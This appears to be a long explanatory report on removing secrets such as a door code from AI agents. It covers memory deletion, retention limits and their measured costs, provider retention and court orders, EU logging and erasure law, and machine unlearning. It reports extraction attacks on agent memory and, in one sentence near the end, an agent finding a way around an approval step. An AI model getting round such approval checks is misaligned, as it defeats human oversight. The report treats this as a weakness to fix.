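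At two to three seconds a question, the 300 questions needed for a 1% limit would take 10 to 15 minutes per fact. This is a rough estimate, because Ramesh timed how long it took to score known answers on an Apple computer, not to write full replies.

| Cost | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Time for questions | 8–12 seconds for four questions (Ramesh) |
| Model calls | About 5,800–6,700 per model for the follow-up tests on format, write-back and separate parts (*AfterDeleteBench*) |
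| False alarms by a write filter | None in 20 harmless near-matches, so the true rate could still be as high as 17% (*AfterDeleteBench*) |
| Time for keeping provenance and rebuilding summaries | Not measured separately from the model's own running time (*AfterDeleteBench*) |
| Human time to review memory changes | Apparently no published figure |
| Delay while a memory waits for approval | Apparently no published figure |

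The lack of measurements matters most for routine review. Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to review an agent's proposed memories carefully, or how soon reviewers start approving everything. As a hypothetical example, reviewing 50 proposed memories a day at 30 seconds each would take a person 25 minutes.

### When the audit keeps the secret

An audit can create new copies of the information it checks for. If an auditor asks "Is Alice's door code still 74200?", the question gives the agent the code, and an agent that saves its conversations may store it again. *MemCut* tests each secret on a fresh copy of the store. An operator could do the same and destroy the copy afterwards, but the saved replies would still contain any code the agent revealed. The operator could delete those replies too, but that would remove evidence that could expose a scoring error.

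Storing a secret's fingerprint is safer than storing its plain text, but only slightly if the secret is short. A five-digit code has only 100,000 possible values, so anyone who obtains the fingerprint and its key can try them all.

The operator needs provenance records to find the copies, so the records have to outlast the copies. OpenClaw keeps its evidence of where entries came from until it has cleaned up everything that depends on it, and tells operators not to delete this evidence by hand to clear an error. Lin and colleagues point out that records of dependencies don't need to contain the deleted text. For example, a record could link summary 12 to message 7 without repeating either. They also point out that any audit data the operator keeps is still subject to the erasure policy.

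### Logging duties and the right to erasure

European law contains both a duty to keep logs and a right to have personal data erased. Under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system works. The guide *Record keeping* explains that organisations using such a system must keep its logs for at least six months, though other laws, including data protection law, can require a different period.

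These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), sets out the right to erasure. The right applies, for example, when personal data is no longer necessary for its original purpose or when someone withdraws the consent on which its use depended.

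| | Logs under the AI Act | Erasure under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Whoever decides why and how to process personal data |
| What the law requires | Automatic event logs, kept by the organisation using the system for at least six months | Erasure without undue delay, if one of the grounds applies |
| When it applies | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Already, since 2018 |
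| Main exceptions | Most systems already on the market before those dates, unless their design changes significantly | Processing necessary for a legal obligation, legal claims and certain public interests |

Alice's personal assistant probably isn't a high-risk system. But suppose she applies for a job and gives the employer's recruitment agent her door code so a courier can deliver a test laptop. She later withdraws her application and asks the employer to erase the code. From December 2027, the employer may have to keep a log of what the agent did with her application.

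The two laws conflict less than they might seem to. The EU wording of Article 17, which activemind.legal reproduces, exempts processing that a legal obligation requires, but only as far as the processing is necessary. Article 12 requires records of relevant events and specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. An employer could therefore keep a log entry such as "14:02, agent read record 8841" and delete the code in record 8841. An employer whose log contains the full text of every message would find it harder to argue that it needs to keep the code.

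The employer could also encrypt the text of messages separately from the event log and destroy the key when a valid erasure request arrives. The log would then still show that the agent read the record and when, but nobody could read the code. Until December 2027, an employer can't rely on the AI Act's logging duty to refuse erasure, although another law might require it to keep the data.

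## How much usefulness do retention limits cost?

An operator can also limit what an agent keeps in the first place, which leaves less to find and erase later. Closure deletion and restored snapshots cost an agent memories only when someone asks for a deletion or something goes wrong. A retention limit applies all the time, including to information that nobody wanted to remove. For Alice's door code, the operator could choose among five limits:

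- No memory between tasks: the agent loses the code when it finishes the task in which she gave it.
- Expiry: the software deletes each memory after a set time, such as 30 days.
- A size cap: the store holds a fixed number of records, so new ones may push out the code.
- Separate stores: the agent can read the code when it schedules the cleaner, but not when it compares insurance offers.
- Summaries only: the software keeps a short version of the conversation and discards Alice's message.

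Retention limits reduce an agent's usefulness more when its later work relies more on earlier work. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts a one-off translation tool, which barely needs memory, with a collaborator on a month-long project, which can't work without it.

### What a restart costs

In *AstroMemBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much usefulness an agent loses when it is reset. They gave an agent 2,240 simulated spacecraft tasks, each with 30 turns of history. In one pair of tasks, the agent has to retract a supply line. The two histories differ only in turn 7, which records either that the line was connected or that a connection was planned but never made. If the line was connected, the agent must disconnect it before stowing it. Otherwise, the agent can stow it right away. The simulation scores each result from 0 to 100.

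The researchers ran the same agent, built on Zhipu's model GLM-5.3-Flash, in the session that contained the history and again after a restart.

| Memory | Same session | After a restart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 21.1 | 62.0 |
| Search over saved pieces of the history | 88.6 | 59.4 | 29.2 |
| Mem0, which extracts and updates facts | 87.6 | 75.7 | 11.9 |

Restarting without memory lowered the agent's score by 62 points. This is probably close to the largest drop a reset can cause, because the researchers designed every task to depend on the history.

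Memory helped less when routine records lengthened the history to about 70,000 tokens. With this longer history, the agent scored 65.3 after a restart with Mem0, 53.0 with search and 21.0 with no memory. The agent also used 50% more tokens with Mem0 than with no memory.

The restart lowered scores on some tasks even when the agent had a memory system. In the longer histories, the three best systems scored above 73 on tasks where the agent could reuse an earlier result. None scored above 50 when the agent had to track several physical operations, or above 41 when it had to save energy for a later task. Memory systems seem better at storing facts than at tracking unfinished work.

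*NavHarness* (2026) tested a milder limit on a navigation agent, which kept its map and notes during each task but couldn't use them in the next one. This lowered its success rate by 14.7 percentage points, to 66.8%. But an agent without external memory did slightly better with a fresh session for each task (58.9%) than with one continuous session (54.9%), so a long conversation isn't always a good substitute for external memory.

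### When tasks don't depend on each other

Memory helps much less when each task can be solved on its own. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 134 household tasks in a text simulation and 148 programming problems to compare agents with and without records of earlier attempts. It tested up to ten memory designs with each of three open models.

With the largest Qwen model tested, the agent completed 22.4% of the household tasks without memory and 21.6–32.1% with it, depending on the memory design. On the programming problems, it solved 17.6% without memory and 13.5–19.6% with it. A design that distilled past attempts into short strategies did best, but only on the household tasks and only with this model. Most of the differences from the agent without memory are small enough to be due to chance.

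An operator who erases everything between unrelated tasks may therefore lose little. The loss is greater with a personal assistant, because Alice would have to repeat her preferences every time.

Two well-known benchmarks compare different kinds of memory with each other, so they don't show how much memory helps compared with having none. They are MemoryAgentBench, introduced in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, and the benchmark in *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The 701 tasks in *MemoryArena* consist of linked steps, such as buying a camera and later a lens that fits it. The baseline agent there rereads its full history, so it has access to everything that happened earlier.

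With GPT-5-mini, that baseline completed an average of 16% of tasks across five kinds of task. Dedicated memory systems completed 12–14%, and search over past records completed 17–20%. Search helped most in web research, where the history of a single task averages over 120,000 tokens. There the agent solved 6% of tasks with its full history and 28% with a simple keyword search. This suggests that an operator can sometimes stop giving the model the whole history without losing performance, though the history still has to be stored.

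### Where the 39% figure comes from

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports a 39% improvement from combining its memory tool with context editing, which removes old tool results from the conversation as it nears the size limit. The figure therefore doesn't show how much memory helps on its own.

Anthropic tested its memory tool and context editing on an internal set of complex search tasks. Together, they improved performance by 39% over a baseline, and context editing alone improved it by 29%. If both percentages use the same baseline, adding the memory tool raised performance by about 8% over context editing alone (1.39 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 1.08).

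Anthropic doesn't report the underlying scores, the number of tasks, or a comparison across sessions, so we can't infer much from the 39% gain about what an agent would lose in a reset. Most of the gain came from removing old material from the context, which is itself a kind of retention limit.

### Summaries instead of messages

An operator who stores only summaries keeps fewer secrets in memory but loses some detail. Chen and colleagues measured both effects in their canary experiment, this time before any deletion and with 500 chat histories for the two main models. Extraction is the share of canaries the researchers got the agent to reveal. Recall is the share of ordinary questions about the user that the agent answered correctly. Each cell lists results for original messages, key facts and one-sentence summaries, in that order.

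| Model and test data | Extraction | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, LongMemEval | 73%, 29%, 27% | 57%, 52%, 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini, LongMemEval | 70%, 28%, 2% | 59%, 54%, 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LongMemEval | 68%, 24%, 8% | 63%, 51%, 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B, LoCoMo | 82%, 30%, 21% | 26%, 22%, 22% |

Storing key facts reduced extraction by more than half in every row. Recall fell by about five points on the two main models, though a stricter check of individual facts showed a loss of at most about two points. The loss was larger on Llama, but that run used only 100 histories, and the researchers attribute part of the difference to the choice of questions.

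One-sentence summaries nearly eliminated extraction on GPT-4o-mini, but on Gemma they reduced it hardly more than key facts did. They also lost more of the exact details, such as numbers and names.

This trade-off would probably be worse for a door code that Alice wants her agent to remember, because storing summaries mostly protects information that users mention in passing.

The loss of usefulness also depends on the task and the software. After a restart in the spacecraft tests with long histories, Mem0, which extracts facts, scored 12 points higher than search over the original text, while LightMem, which compresses the history, scored 23 points lower than that search. In a study by He and colleagues, agents with searchable records performed better than agents with heavily condensed memories when later steps needed exact details, such as a formula or a time slot in a travel plan.

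### Fetching less from the same store

An operator can also leave the stored messages alone and limit how many of them reach the model. On Gemma, Chen and colleagues varied the number of pieces that the search fetched for each question:

| Pieces of original text fetched | Extraction | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 83% | 60% |
| 6 | 90% | 66% |

Fetching more from memory helped both the user and the attacker. When the memory held only summaries, fetching more barely changed extraction on LongMemEval, whose histories are short. On LoCoMo, whose histories are longer, extraction from key facts still rose from 20% to 34% with more fetching.

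Retention limits and usefulness do not conflict in some tasks that require action rather than answers. Huang and colleagues found that fetching five past strategies instead of one lowered success on household tasks by about seven points. An agent that used simple search over past attempts did worse than one with no memory. Measurements on a smaller model suggest that this happens because the model attends less to its current situation as the software fetches more.

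Similarly, *Remember When It Matters* (2026) reports that showing an agent its entire memory at every step scored 2.8 points lower than showing it only what was relevant at the time. For such agents, fetching less could improve both privacy and performance, but it doesn't erase anything from the store.

### When old memories are worse than none

Suppose Alice changes her code from 74218 to 74200, and the agent keeps sending visitors the old one. An agent with no memory would at least have to ask her for the code. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *TEPA*, using simulations where the right tool for a task changed without notice. They ran the simulation with 50 random seeds and 160 tasks per run.

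Append-only memory, which saves everything and removes nothing, did well while the right answers stayed the same. The table shows the results after those answers had fully reversed.

| Memory | Tasks completed after the reversal |
|---|---|
| Append-only | 21.0% |
| None | 30.9% |
| Emptied whenever the software notices a failure | 79.6% |
| TEPA | 95.0% |

TEPA files each memory under a topic, such as "Alice's door code", and stops using it when enough new evidence on the same topic contradicts it. The remaining failures mostly came just after the information changed, before that evidence had built up. Emptying the memory after a failure also worked far better than never having a memory, so a well-timed reset can be useful.

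A simple condition explains when append-only memory does more harm than good. Let ξ be the chance that the agent retrieves an outdated memory, η the chance that it then follows that memory, and b the benefit of the memories that are still correct. Having no memory is better if

ξη > b

For example, if an outdated memory comes up in 50% of tasks and the agent follows it 80% of the time, the memory causes failures in 40% of tasks. If the correct memories raise the success rate by only 30 points, the agent would do better with an empty store.

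These simulations used fixed rules in place of a language model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real agents. In another simulation, where user preferences changed, append-only memory succeeded 13.8% of the time after a reversal, compared with 83.7% for no memory. A version of TEPA that tests memories before using them reached 87.2%, but the researchers could not detect any advantage over having no memory across the whole run.

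Zhou and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on MemoryAgentBench questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58.3% correctly with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA. Replacing each old fact with the latest one did equally well. But TEPA's score dropped to 4% on questions that required combining several facts.

TEPA keeps withdrawn memories in an archive for later checks. It can stop an agent from using Alice's former address, but it doesn't erase the address.

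### Choosing which experiences to keep

Agents can also repeat their own mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when an agent retrieves a past task similar to the current one, it tends to produce similar output. If the earlier output was wrong, the agent may copy the error and save it again.

The researchers tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned driving routes over a few seconds, and one classified network attacks. The health records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly with only its 100 starting examples, and 13.0% when it saved every result. Its accuracy was 31.4% when it saved only results that another model judged good, and 38.9% when it saved only those that matched the known correct answer.

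They then added rules for deleting experiences. Deletion by use removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved during a recent period. Deletion by value removes records that the agent has retrieved several times with poor results on average. The reliable judge in the table compares each result with the correct answer, and the weak judge is a language model. The last column gives the number of records left, in the same order as the agents.

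| Judge and deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Network attacks | Records left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, no deletion | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% | 1,012; 1,178; 860 |
| Reliable, by use | 39.0% | 50.9% | 61.8% | 302; 467; 148 |
| Reliable, by value | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% | 784; 846; 755 |
| Reliable, both rules | 42.9% | 49.8% | 63.5% | 248; 323; 82 |
| Weak, no deletion | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% | 1,881; 1,161; 1,083 |
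| Weak, by use | 30.3% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 379; 426; 163 |
| Weak, by value | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | 1,818; 1,019; 1,115 |
| Weak, both rules | 29.5% | 35.6% | 53.8% | 377; 372; 160 |

Deletion by use removed 60–85% of the records and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points. Deletion by value improved all three agents when the judge was reliable, but lowered the network agent's performance by 7.6 points when the judge was weak. An operator rarely has the correct answers, so the results with the weak judge are probably more realistic. A newer model might be a better judge than the ones in this 2025 study.

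### Expiry by age, use and value

Of the three ways to choose what to delete, expiry by age is the easiest to explain to a user ("we delete everything after 30 days") and the only one that guarantees removal by a set date. It does the most harm to tasks that depend on old but still valid information, such as remembering an allergy or following a standing instruction.

Age is also a poor guide to what is out of date. If Alice changes her code today, yesterday's memory of it is wrong. In the DeepSeek test, keeping only a window of recent facts did no better than keeping everything (58.0% against 58.3%), and favouring recent facts did worse (51.0%). Nobody seems to have measured how much usefulness an ordinary assistant loses when its memories are kept for a fixed period such as 30 or 90 days.

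Expiry by use keeps whatever the agent needs often. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a gradual version, in which a memory's weight follows a Weibull curve:

w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory successfully, η (a different quantity from the one above) sets how quickly the memory fades, and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, a code's weight falls to 37% after 30 days without use and to 5% after 90 days. Each successful use resets t to zero, so a code that the agent uses every week would never expire.

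This rule hurts performance on rare tasks most. An agent might forget where Alice keeps her spare key because she needs it only once a year. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, warns that aggressive pruning can erase rare but essential knowledge. It also notes that many systems avoid deleting memories when storage is cheap, so an "expired" memory may still be stored and only rank lower in retrieval.

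Of the three, deletion by value improves an agent's work most, but it requires someone or something that can tell good results from bad ones, so it helps least on tasks where quality is hard to judge. It is also the least useful for privacy. Under Xiong and colleagues' rule, a record becomes eligible for deletion only after the agent has retrieved it several times, so a secret that the agent never retrieves would stay forever.

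The best deletion rule can also depend on the tasks. When the researchers grouped the health questions so that the kind of task changed abruptly, deleting by value alone did worse than using both rules together.

### How small can the store be?

The size of a memory cap may matter less than the rule for what to remove. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) found that memory size did not significantly affect how coherent simulated agents were, how often they reached their goals or how well they protected private information. The software showed the model only a few memories at a time, so a larger store added little. The removal rule did matter, because time-based rules dropped recent links that conversations relied on, while importance-based rules kept what the agents needed for their goals.

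An agent can still perform well under a very tight cap if the software keeps the right text. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) describes a small learned filter that selects what to keep without information about what the agent will need later. On tasks with everyday apps, agents using it achieved 93% of the success rate of agents that kept their entire history. In one example with a 2,048-token limit, removing the oldest text first lost details needed for the task, and so did having a model compress the history. This cap applies to an agent's working context during a task, so the result may not hold for a memory store that covers months.

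A temporary memory cap can leave an agent less capable even after the cap is lifted. *CrystalMem* (2026) reports that agents which lost abilities when the operator shrank their memory didn't automatically regain them when the operator enlarged it again. The deletions had removed the experience behind those abilities, so the agents had to relearn them.

Some products don't allow a strict cap. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) reports that Letta, which manages its own memory, has no enforceable limit on the number of records, and that A-MEM has no way to verify that an individual record has been deleted.

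### Limits and their costs

The figures below come from different agents and tests, so they can't be used to rank the limits. Under every limit, logs and backups remain unless the operator clears them too.

| Limit | What it removes | Measured cost | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory between tasks | Everything from earlier tasks that the agent didn't save elsewhere | 62 points out of 100 on spacecraft tasks built to need history; from a 10-point loss to a 4-point gain on separate household and programming tasks | Cost for ordinary personal assistants |
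| Expiry by age | Everything older than the limit | No direct measurement | Cost of a fixed period, such as 30 days |
| Expiry by use | What the agent hasn't needed recently | At most 1.5 points, with 60–85% fewer records | Harm from losing rare but important facts |
| Deletion by value | What has led to poor results | A gain of 1–4 points with a reliable judge; between a 1-point gain and an 8-point loss with a weak one | Effect on sensitive information |
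| Size cap | Whatever the removal rule ranks lowest | About 7% of successes with a learned filter on working context | Cost for a store that covers months |
| Separate store for each task | What the agent learned in other tasks | 14.7 points in navigation | Cost for office work or personal assistance |
| Separate store for each user | What the agent learned from other users | No measurement found | The whole cost |
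| Key facts instead of messages | Most details that users mention in passing | 4–5 points of recall on the two main models, 12 on a third | Cost when the secret is something the agent needs |

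## Which knowledge can no reset take back?

The deletions, rollbacks and retention limits described so far all work on stores that the operator controls. Ameur and colleagues name three things that no storage scheme can remove: what the model's weights already contain, the same information in other sources, and anything that left the system before the deletion request. A fourth is the records that the company running the model keeps under its own rules.

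*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, distinguishes everything a removal request covers from the part the operator can change and inspect. A request to remove Alice's door code can cover much more than the operator can change and inspect.

### Copies that have left the agent

Suppose Alice's agent has emailed the code to her cleaner, put it in a support ticket for the lock's manufacturer, saved it in a shared code repository and passed it to a delivery company's agent. If the operator then erases her message and everything derived from it within the agent, all four outside copies remain. Selective replay wouldn't remove them either, because it assumes that no action has taken effect outside the agent.

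Each copy has a different owner. The manufacturer can delete the ticket but may have backups. Updating the file in the repository leaves the old version in the history, and anyone who downloaded the repository may have that history too. The delivery company's agent may have written its own summaries, which only its operator can trace. Even *Agentic Unlearning*, which tracks how memories depend on each other, says its tracking may miss information that flows between agents.

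Some copies leave the session without anyone deciding to send them. For example, when Anthropic's web fetch tool requests a page, the site's publisher may keep the requested address, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. If the agent put the code in that address, the code could end up in the publisher's server log.

Copies can also outlast a deletion within one product. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't delete a file the user saved separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Disconnecting an app stops future access to its data, but the data stays in conversations that already used it.

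The operator can ask the other owners to delete their copies, but needs a log of outgoing messages and tool calls to know whom to ask. As Xu and colleagues point out, an acknowledgment from an outside party doesn't verify that anything has been deleted. A person, such as the cleaner, may also remember the code after deleting their copy.

### What the provider keeps

Most operators rent their model from a provider, which may store the requests and replies. The table shows how long two providers store them, according to their documentation in late 2026.

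| What the provider holds | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A chat that a consumer has deleted | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Requests and replies from developers' software | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; at least 30 days in the Responses API's store by default | Up to 30 days |
| State of agents hosted by the provider | Until the developer deletes it | Until the developer deletes it |
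| Prompt cache | Up to 24 hours | In memory, for the cache's set lifetime |
| Flagged content | Longer than 30 days if necessary to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |

The exceptions matter more than the usual 30-day deletion period. OpenAI doesn't promise to delete a chat that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company keeps safety scores for flagged consumer chats for up to seven years, and data associated with user feedback for five years. So if Alice clicked "thumbs down" on a reply that contained her code, deleting the chat might not remove every copy of the code.

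Businesses can ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and replies after answering. This has to be in place before the agent receives the secret, and it has exceptions. Anthropic excludes agents that it hosts and may still keep flagged content for up to two years. OpenAI still stores data for features that need it, such as saved conversations, even for customers with zero retention.

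How long a provider keeps data can also depend on the model. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models on every platform so that it could look for misuse, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Companies in regulated industries objected. In September, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new system was ready. That system will store the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

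The headline overstates the policy. In November, Anthropic still listed 30-day retention as the rule for these models, including the newer Fable 5.2, unless it expressly authorises an exception. Storing the data in the customer's cloud would give the operator more control over it, but the operator would also have one more store to deal with after a deletion request.

### When a court stops deletion

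A provider may also have to keep data longer than its own deletion schedule allows. In May 2025, in the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and developers without a zero-retention agreement. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt.

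If Alice had deleted a chat containing her door code that June, it would have disappeared from her account, but OpenAI would have kept a copy under the order. The order didn't affect customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve.

The judge lifted OpenAI's general duty to preserve ChatGPT data on 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, though OpenAI says its obligation ended on 26 September. Willison (2025) noted that logs already saved would still be accessible for the case and that OpenAI had to keep data on accounts flagged by the newspaper. That October, OpenAI said it would continue to store a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access.

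### From conversations into weights

Providers may also train models on conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business data without permission, and consumers can choose whether to allow it. If a Claude user allows it, Anthropic may keep their de-identified chats for up to five years for training. Deleting a chat or turning the setting off keeps the data out of future training, but it stays in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

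A model may memorize a door code that it saw in training. If the model is rented, only its provider can remove the code, and retraining a large model to remove one code would be prohibitively expensive.

If an experimental agent stores its experience in an adapter (a small add-on set of weights), the operator can delete the adapter or restore an earlier version, but the agent also loses everything else it learned over the same period. To remove only one fact, the operator needs machine unlearning.

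### Cleaning memory and weights together

Unlearning is harder when an agent has its own memory, because a fact can pass from the weights into new memories, and from old memories into the weights in the next round of training. *Agentic Unlearning* calls this backflow and proposes Synchronized Backflow Unlearning to counter it.

The method cleans the memory first, so that the later training doesn't draw on the deleted text. It then trains the model to minimize

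L = L_keep + λT² · KL(p ‖ p_random)

L_keep is the model's error on questions it should still answer. The second term applies to questions it should forget, and measures how far the model's answer probabilities p are from those of an untrained model with random weights. This term is meant to make the model uncertain rather than confidently wrong. λ sets how strongly the training favours forgetting, and T smooths the probabilities.

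The researchers tested this on an 8-billion-parameter medical model. The table shows their results for 100 exam questions that the agent was supposed to forget.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the questions to forget | 89.3% | 73.0% |
| Accuracy on new questions | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Memory accuracy on the questions to forget | 78% | 14% |
| Memory accuracy on questions to keep | 54% | 56% |
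| Attack that guesses whether a question was in the data (0.5 is chance) | 0.637 | 0.552 |

The memory results are the clearest success. The drop in accuracy from 89.3% to 73.0% on the 100 deleted questions is harder to interpret. Before the unlearning, the model did about as well on these questions as on new ones, so its accuracy showed no advantage from having seen them. Afterwards, it did almost 20 points worse on them than on new ones. An otherwise identical model that had never seen them would presumably score about 90%, so the method seems to have added a weakness as well as removing knowledge. Someone could use that weakness to work out which questions the operator had deleted.

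The attack result is better evidence of forgetting, since it moved towards chance. Both parts of the method contributed. Cleaning only the memory left the attack at 0.621, and changing only the weights left it at 0.583. But the experiment used public exam questions, which a model can often answer from general medical knowledge, so it doesn't show how well the method would remove a patient's name or a door code.

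### How well does unlearning work?

AUBench, a benchmark from October 2026, tests unlearning in an agent that can draw on its weights, a persistent memory and a search tool. Lin, Xu and colleagues built it from 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors (*Can Agents Truly Forget?*, 2026). The agent has to forget ten authors, who account for 200 of the questions, and remember the rest. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the agent's words overlap with the correct answer.

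When the models answered from their weights alone, the three unlearning methods either removed little or damaged other knowledge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the gentlest method lowered the score on the forgotten authors only from 49.8 to 47.9. The strongest lowered it to 27.0, but the score on the other authors also fell, from 50.2 to 34.4. On Qwen3 8B, the strongest method lowered the score on the forgotten authors from 43.6 to 16.8 and the score on the other authors almost as much, from 43.4 to 19.1.

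Forgetting was also uneven. On Qwen, one method cut the score for questions about the authors' names from 51.0 to 1.7, but the score for questions about their parents and family fell only from 46.1 to 31.0. The models tended to invent an answer in place of the forgotten one, so an agent that had unlearned Alice's code this way might send the cleaner a wrong code without warning.

These are small models and older unlearning methods, so better results may be possible. Still, an operator can't rely on unlearning to delete a single fact. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing a model alone is not enough to show that information has been removed from a system that has other stores and keeps changing.

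### Finding the fact again

Even perfect unlearning wouldn't stop an agent from looking the fact up. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave unlearned models tools such as web search and document retrieval, and tested the models on facts about public figures and the *Harry Potter* books. The scores again measure overlap with the correct answer, so a lower score means less recovery.

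| Model and topic | Original, no tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools | After extra training, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3 4B, *Harry Potter* | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, *Harry Potter* | 17.7 | 10.0 | 32.9 | 22.4 |

In two of the three cases, the unlearned model with tools revealed more than the original model did without them. Unlearning also generally made the models use tools more often on questions about the forgotten topics.

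The extra training in the last column uses simulated tools. It rewards the model for declining to reveal a forgotten fact, penalizes it for searching for the fact, and penalizes it most for giving the answer. It also rewards correct answers to other questions so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The training closed only part of the gap, and the model may still reveal a fact if a tool returns it in a form the training didn't cover.

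AUBench's results look contradictory at first, because search lowered the scores. The table gives averages over the three unlearning methods.

| What the agent could use | Llama, forgotten authors | Llama, other authors | Qwen, forgotten authors | Qwen, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights before unlearning | 49.8 | 50.2 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Weights after unlearning | 39.5 | 44.5 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
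| The same, with memory | 40.9 | 62.6 | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| The same, with search | 15.9 | 21.6 | 9.9 | 13.0 |
| The same, with memory and search | 17.9 | 26.0 | 23.2 | 53.7 |

With search, the agents did badly on questions about all the authors, so the low scores don't show that they forgot better. Qwen returned nothing in a quarter to more than half of its answers about the forgotten authors. In one case, an agent answered a question about one author by describing another author's childhood. But in the experiments by Chen, Liu and colleagues, tools improved answers about related topics that the model was allowed to discuss, so those experiments better test whether a working agent can find a fact again.

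Adding memory and search also changed which method looked best. On Qwen, the method that scored lowest on questions about the forgotten authors from weights alone (16.8) scored highest in the full agent (36.9). That agent called the search tool for only 0.5% of those questions, so search can explain very little of the increase.

Memory may not have restored the forgotten facts, however. Lin, Xu and colleagues built the memory and the search pages separately from the unlearning and used the same ones for every model, so they didn't test deleting facts from the model, the memory and the search pages together. Their paper is also inconsistent about what those stores contain. They write in one place that neither holds any record of the forgotten authors, but elsewhere describe a search collection covering all 200 authors. If the forgotten authors are missing from both, the higher scores with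 memory may come from general wording or similar authors.

For a private fact such as Alice's door code, the operator can limit where the agent looks. Disconnecting her mailbox would stop the agent from finding the email to the cleaner, but it would also stop everything else the agent does with her mail. Filtering tool results would be less disruptive, but the filter could miss a paraphrase of the code or several clues that together let the agent infer it.

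### Making the knowledge worthless

It would be simpler for Alice to change her door code than to track down every copy of 74200. The cleaner, the provider and the delivery company's agent may still have the old code, but it would no longer open the door.

The same works for many secrets that agents handle. Suppose an agent puts an access token, a string of characters that lets software into an account, into a support ticket at 9:00. The token opens a company's customer database, and someone notices the mistake at 11:00. The operator can then do the following:

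1. Revoke the token at once, before looking for copies. From then on, the database rejects it wherever it came from.
2. Check the database's access log from 9:00 until the revocation. An intruder may have downloaded records or created another account that still works.
3. Issue a new token with fewer permissions and a short lifetime. The software should attach it to requests outside the model's context, so that the agent can't copy it into a ticket again.
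4. Delete the old token from the agent's memory, mainly so that the agent doesn't keep trying to use it.

Revocation protects the database from then on, but it doesn't take back customer records that an intruder has already copied. A new secret must also be unrelated to the old one, unlike Alice's change from 74218 to 74200. Encryption keys are another exception, because someone who has the old key and the encrypted file can still read that file after the owner switches to a new key.

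A diagnosis can't be replaced in this way. Suppose Alice's agent reads a letter from her clinic and sends her diagnosis to an insurance comparison service and her employer's scheduling agent. The operator should first stop the agent from sending it again by suspending the tools it used and erasing the letter's contents, and everything derived from them, from its memory. If Alice used a consumer product, she can delete the chat and turn off training, but neither step removes the diagnosis from a model already trained on it.

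The operator can then ask the insurance service and the employer to delete their copies, and record what each says it did. Alice also needs to know who received the diagnosis and when, because she may want to object to how they use it. If a manager has already read it, only the law or company policy can still protect her, by limiting what the manager may do with it.

A trade secret such as a recipe can't be taken back from a competitor who has understood it, since they no longer need the document. A learned technique usually can't be taken back either, but the operator can sometimes remove the weakness it relies on. If an agent has found a way around an approval step, fixing that step protects against every agent and person who knows the workaround, whereas deleting the agent's notes affects only that agent.

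It therefore makes sense to give an agent replaceable information wherever the task allows. For the cleaner, Alice could create a guest code that expires on Friday evening. The employer's scheduling agent would have needed only "unavailable on Tuesday morning."
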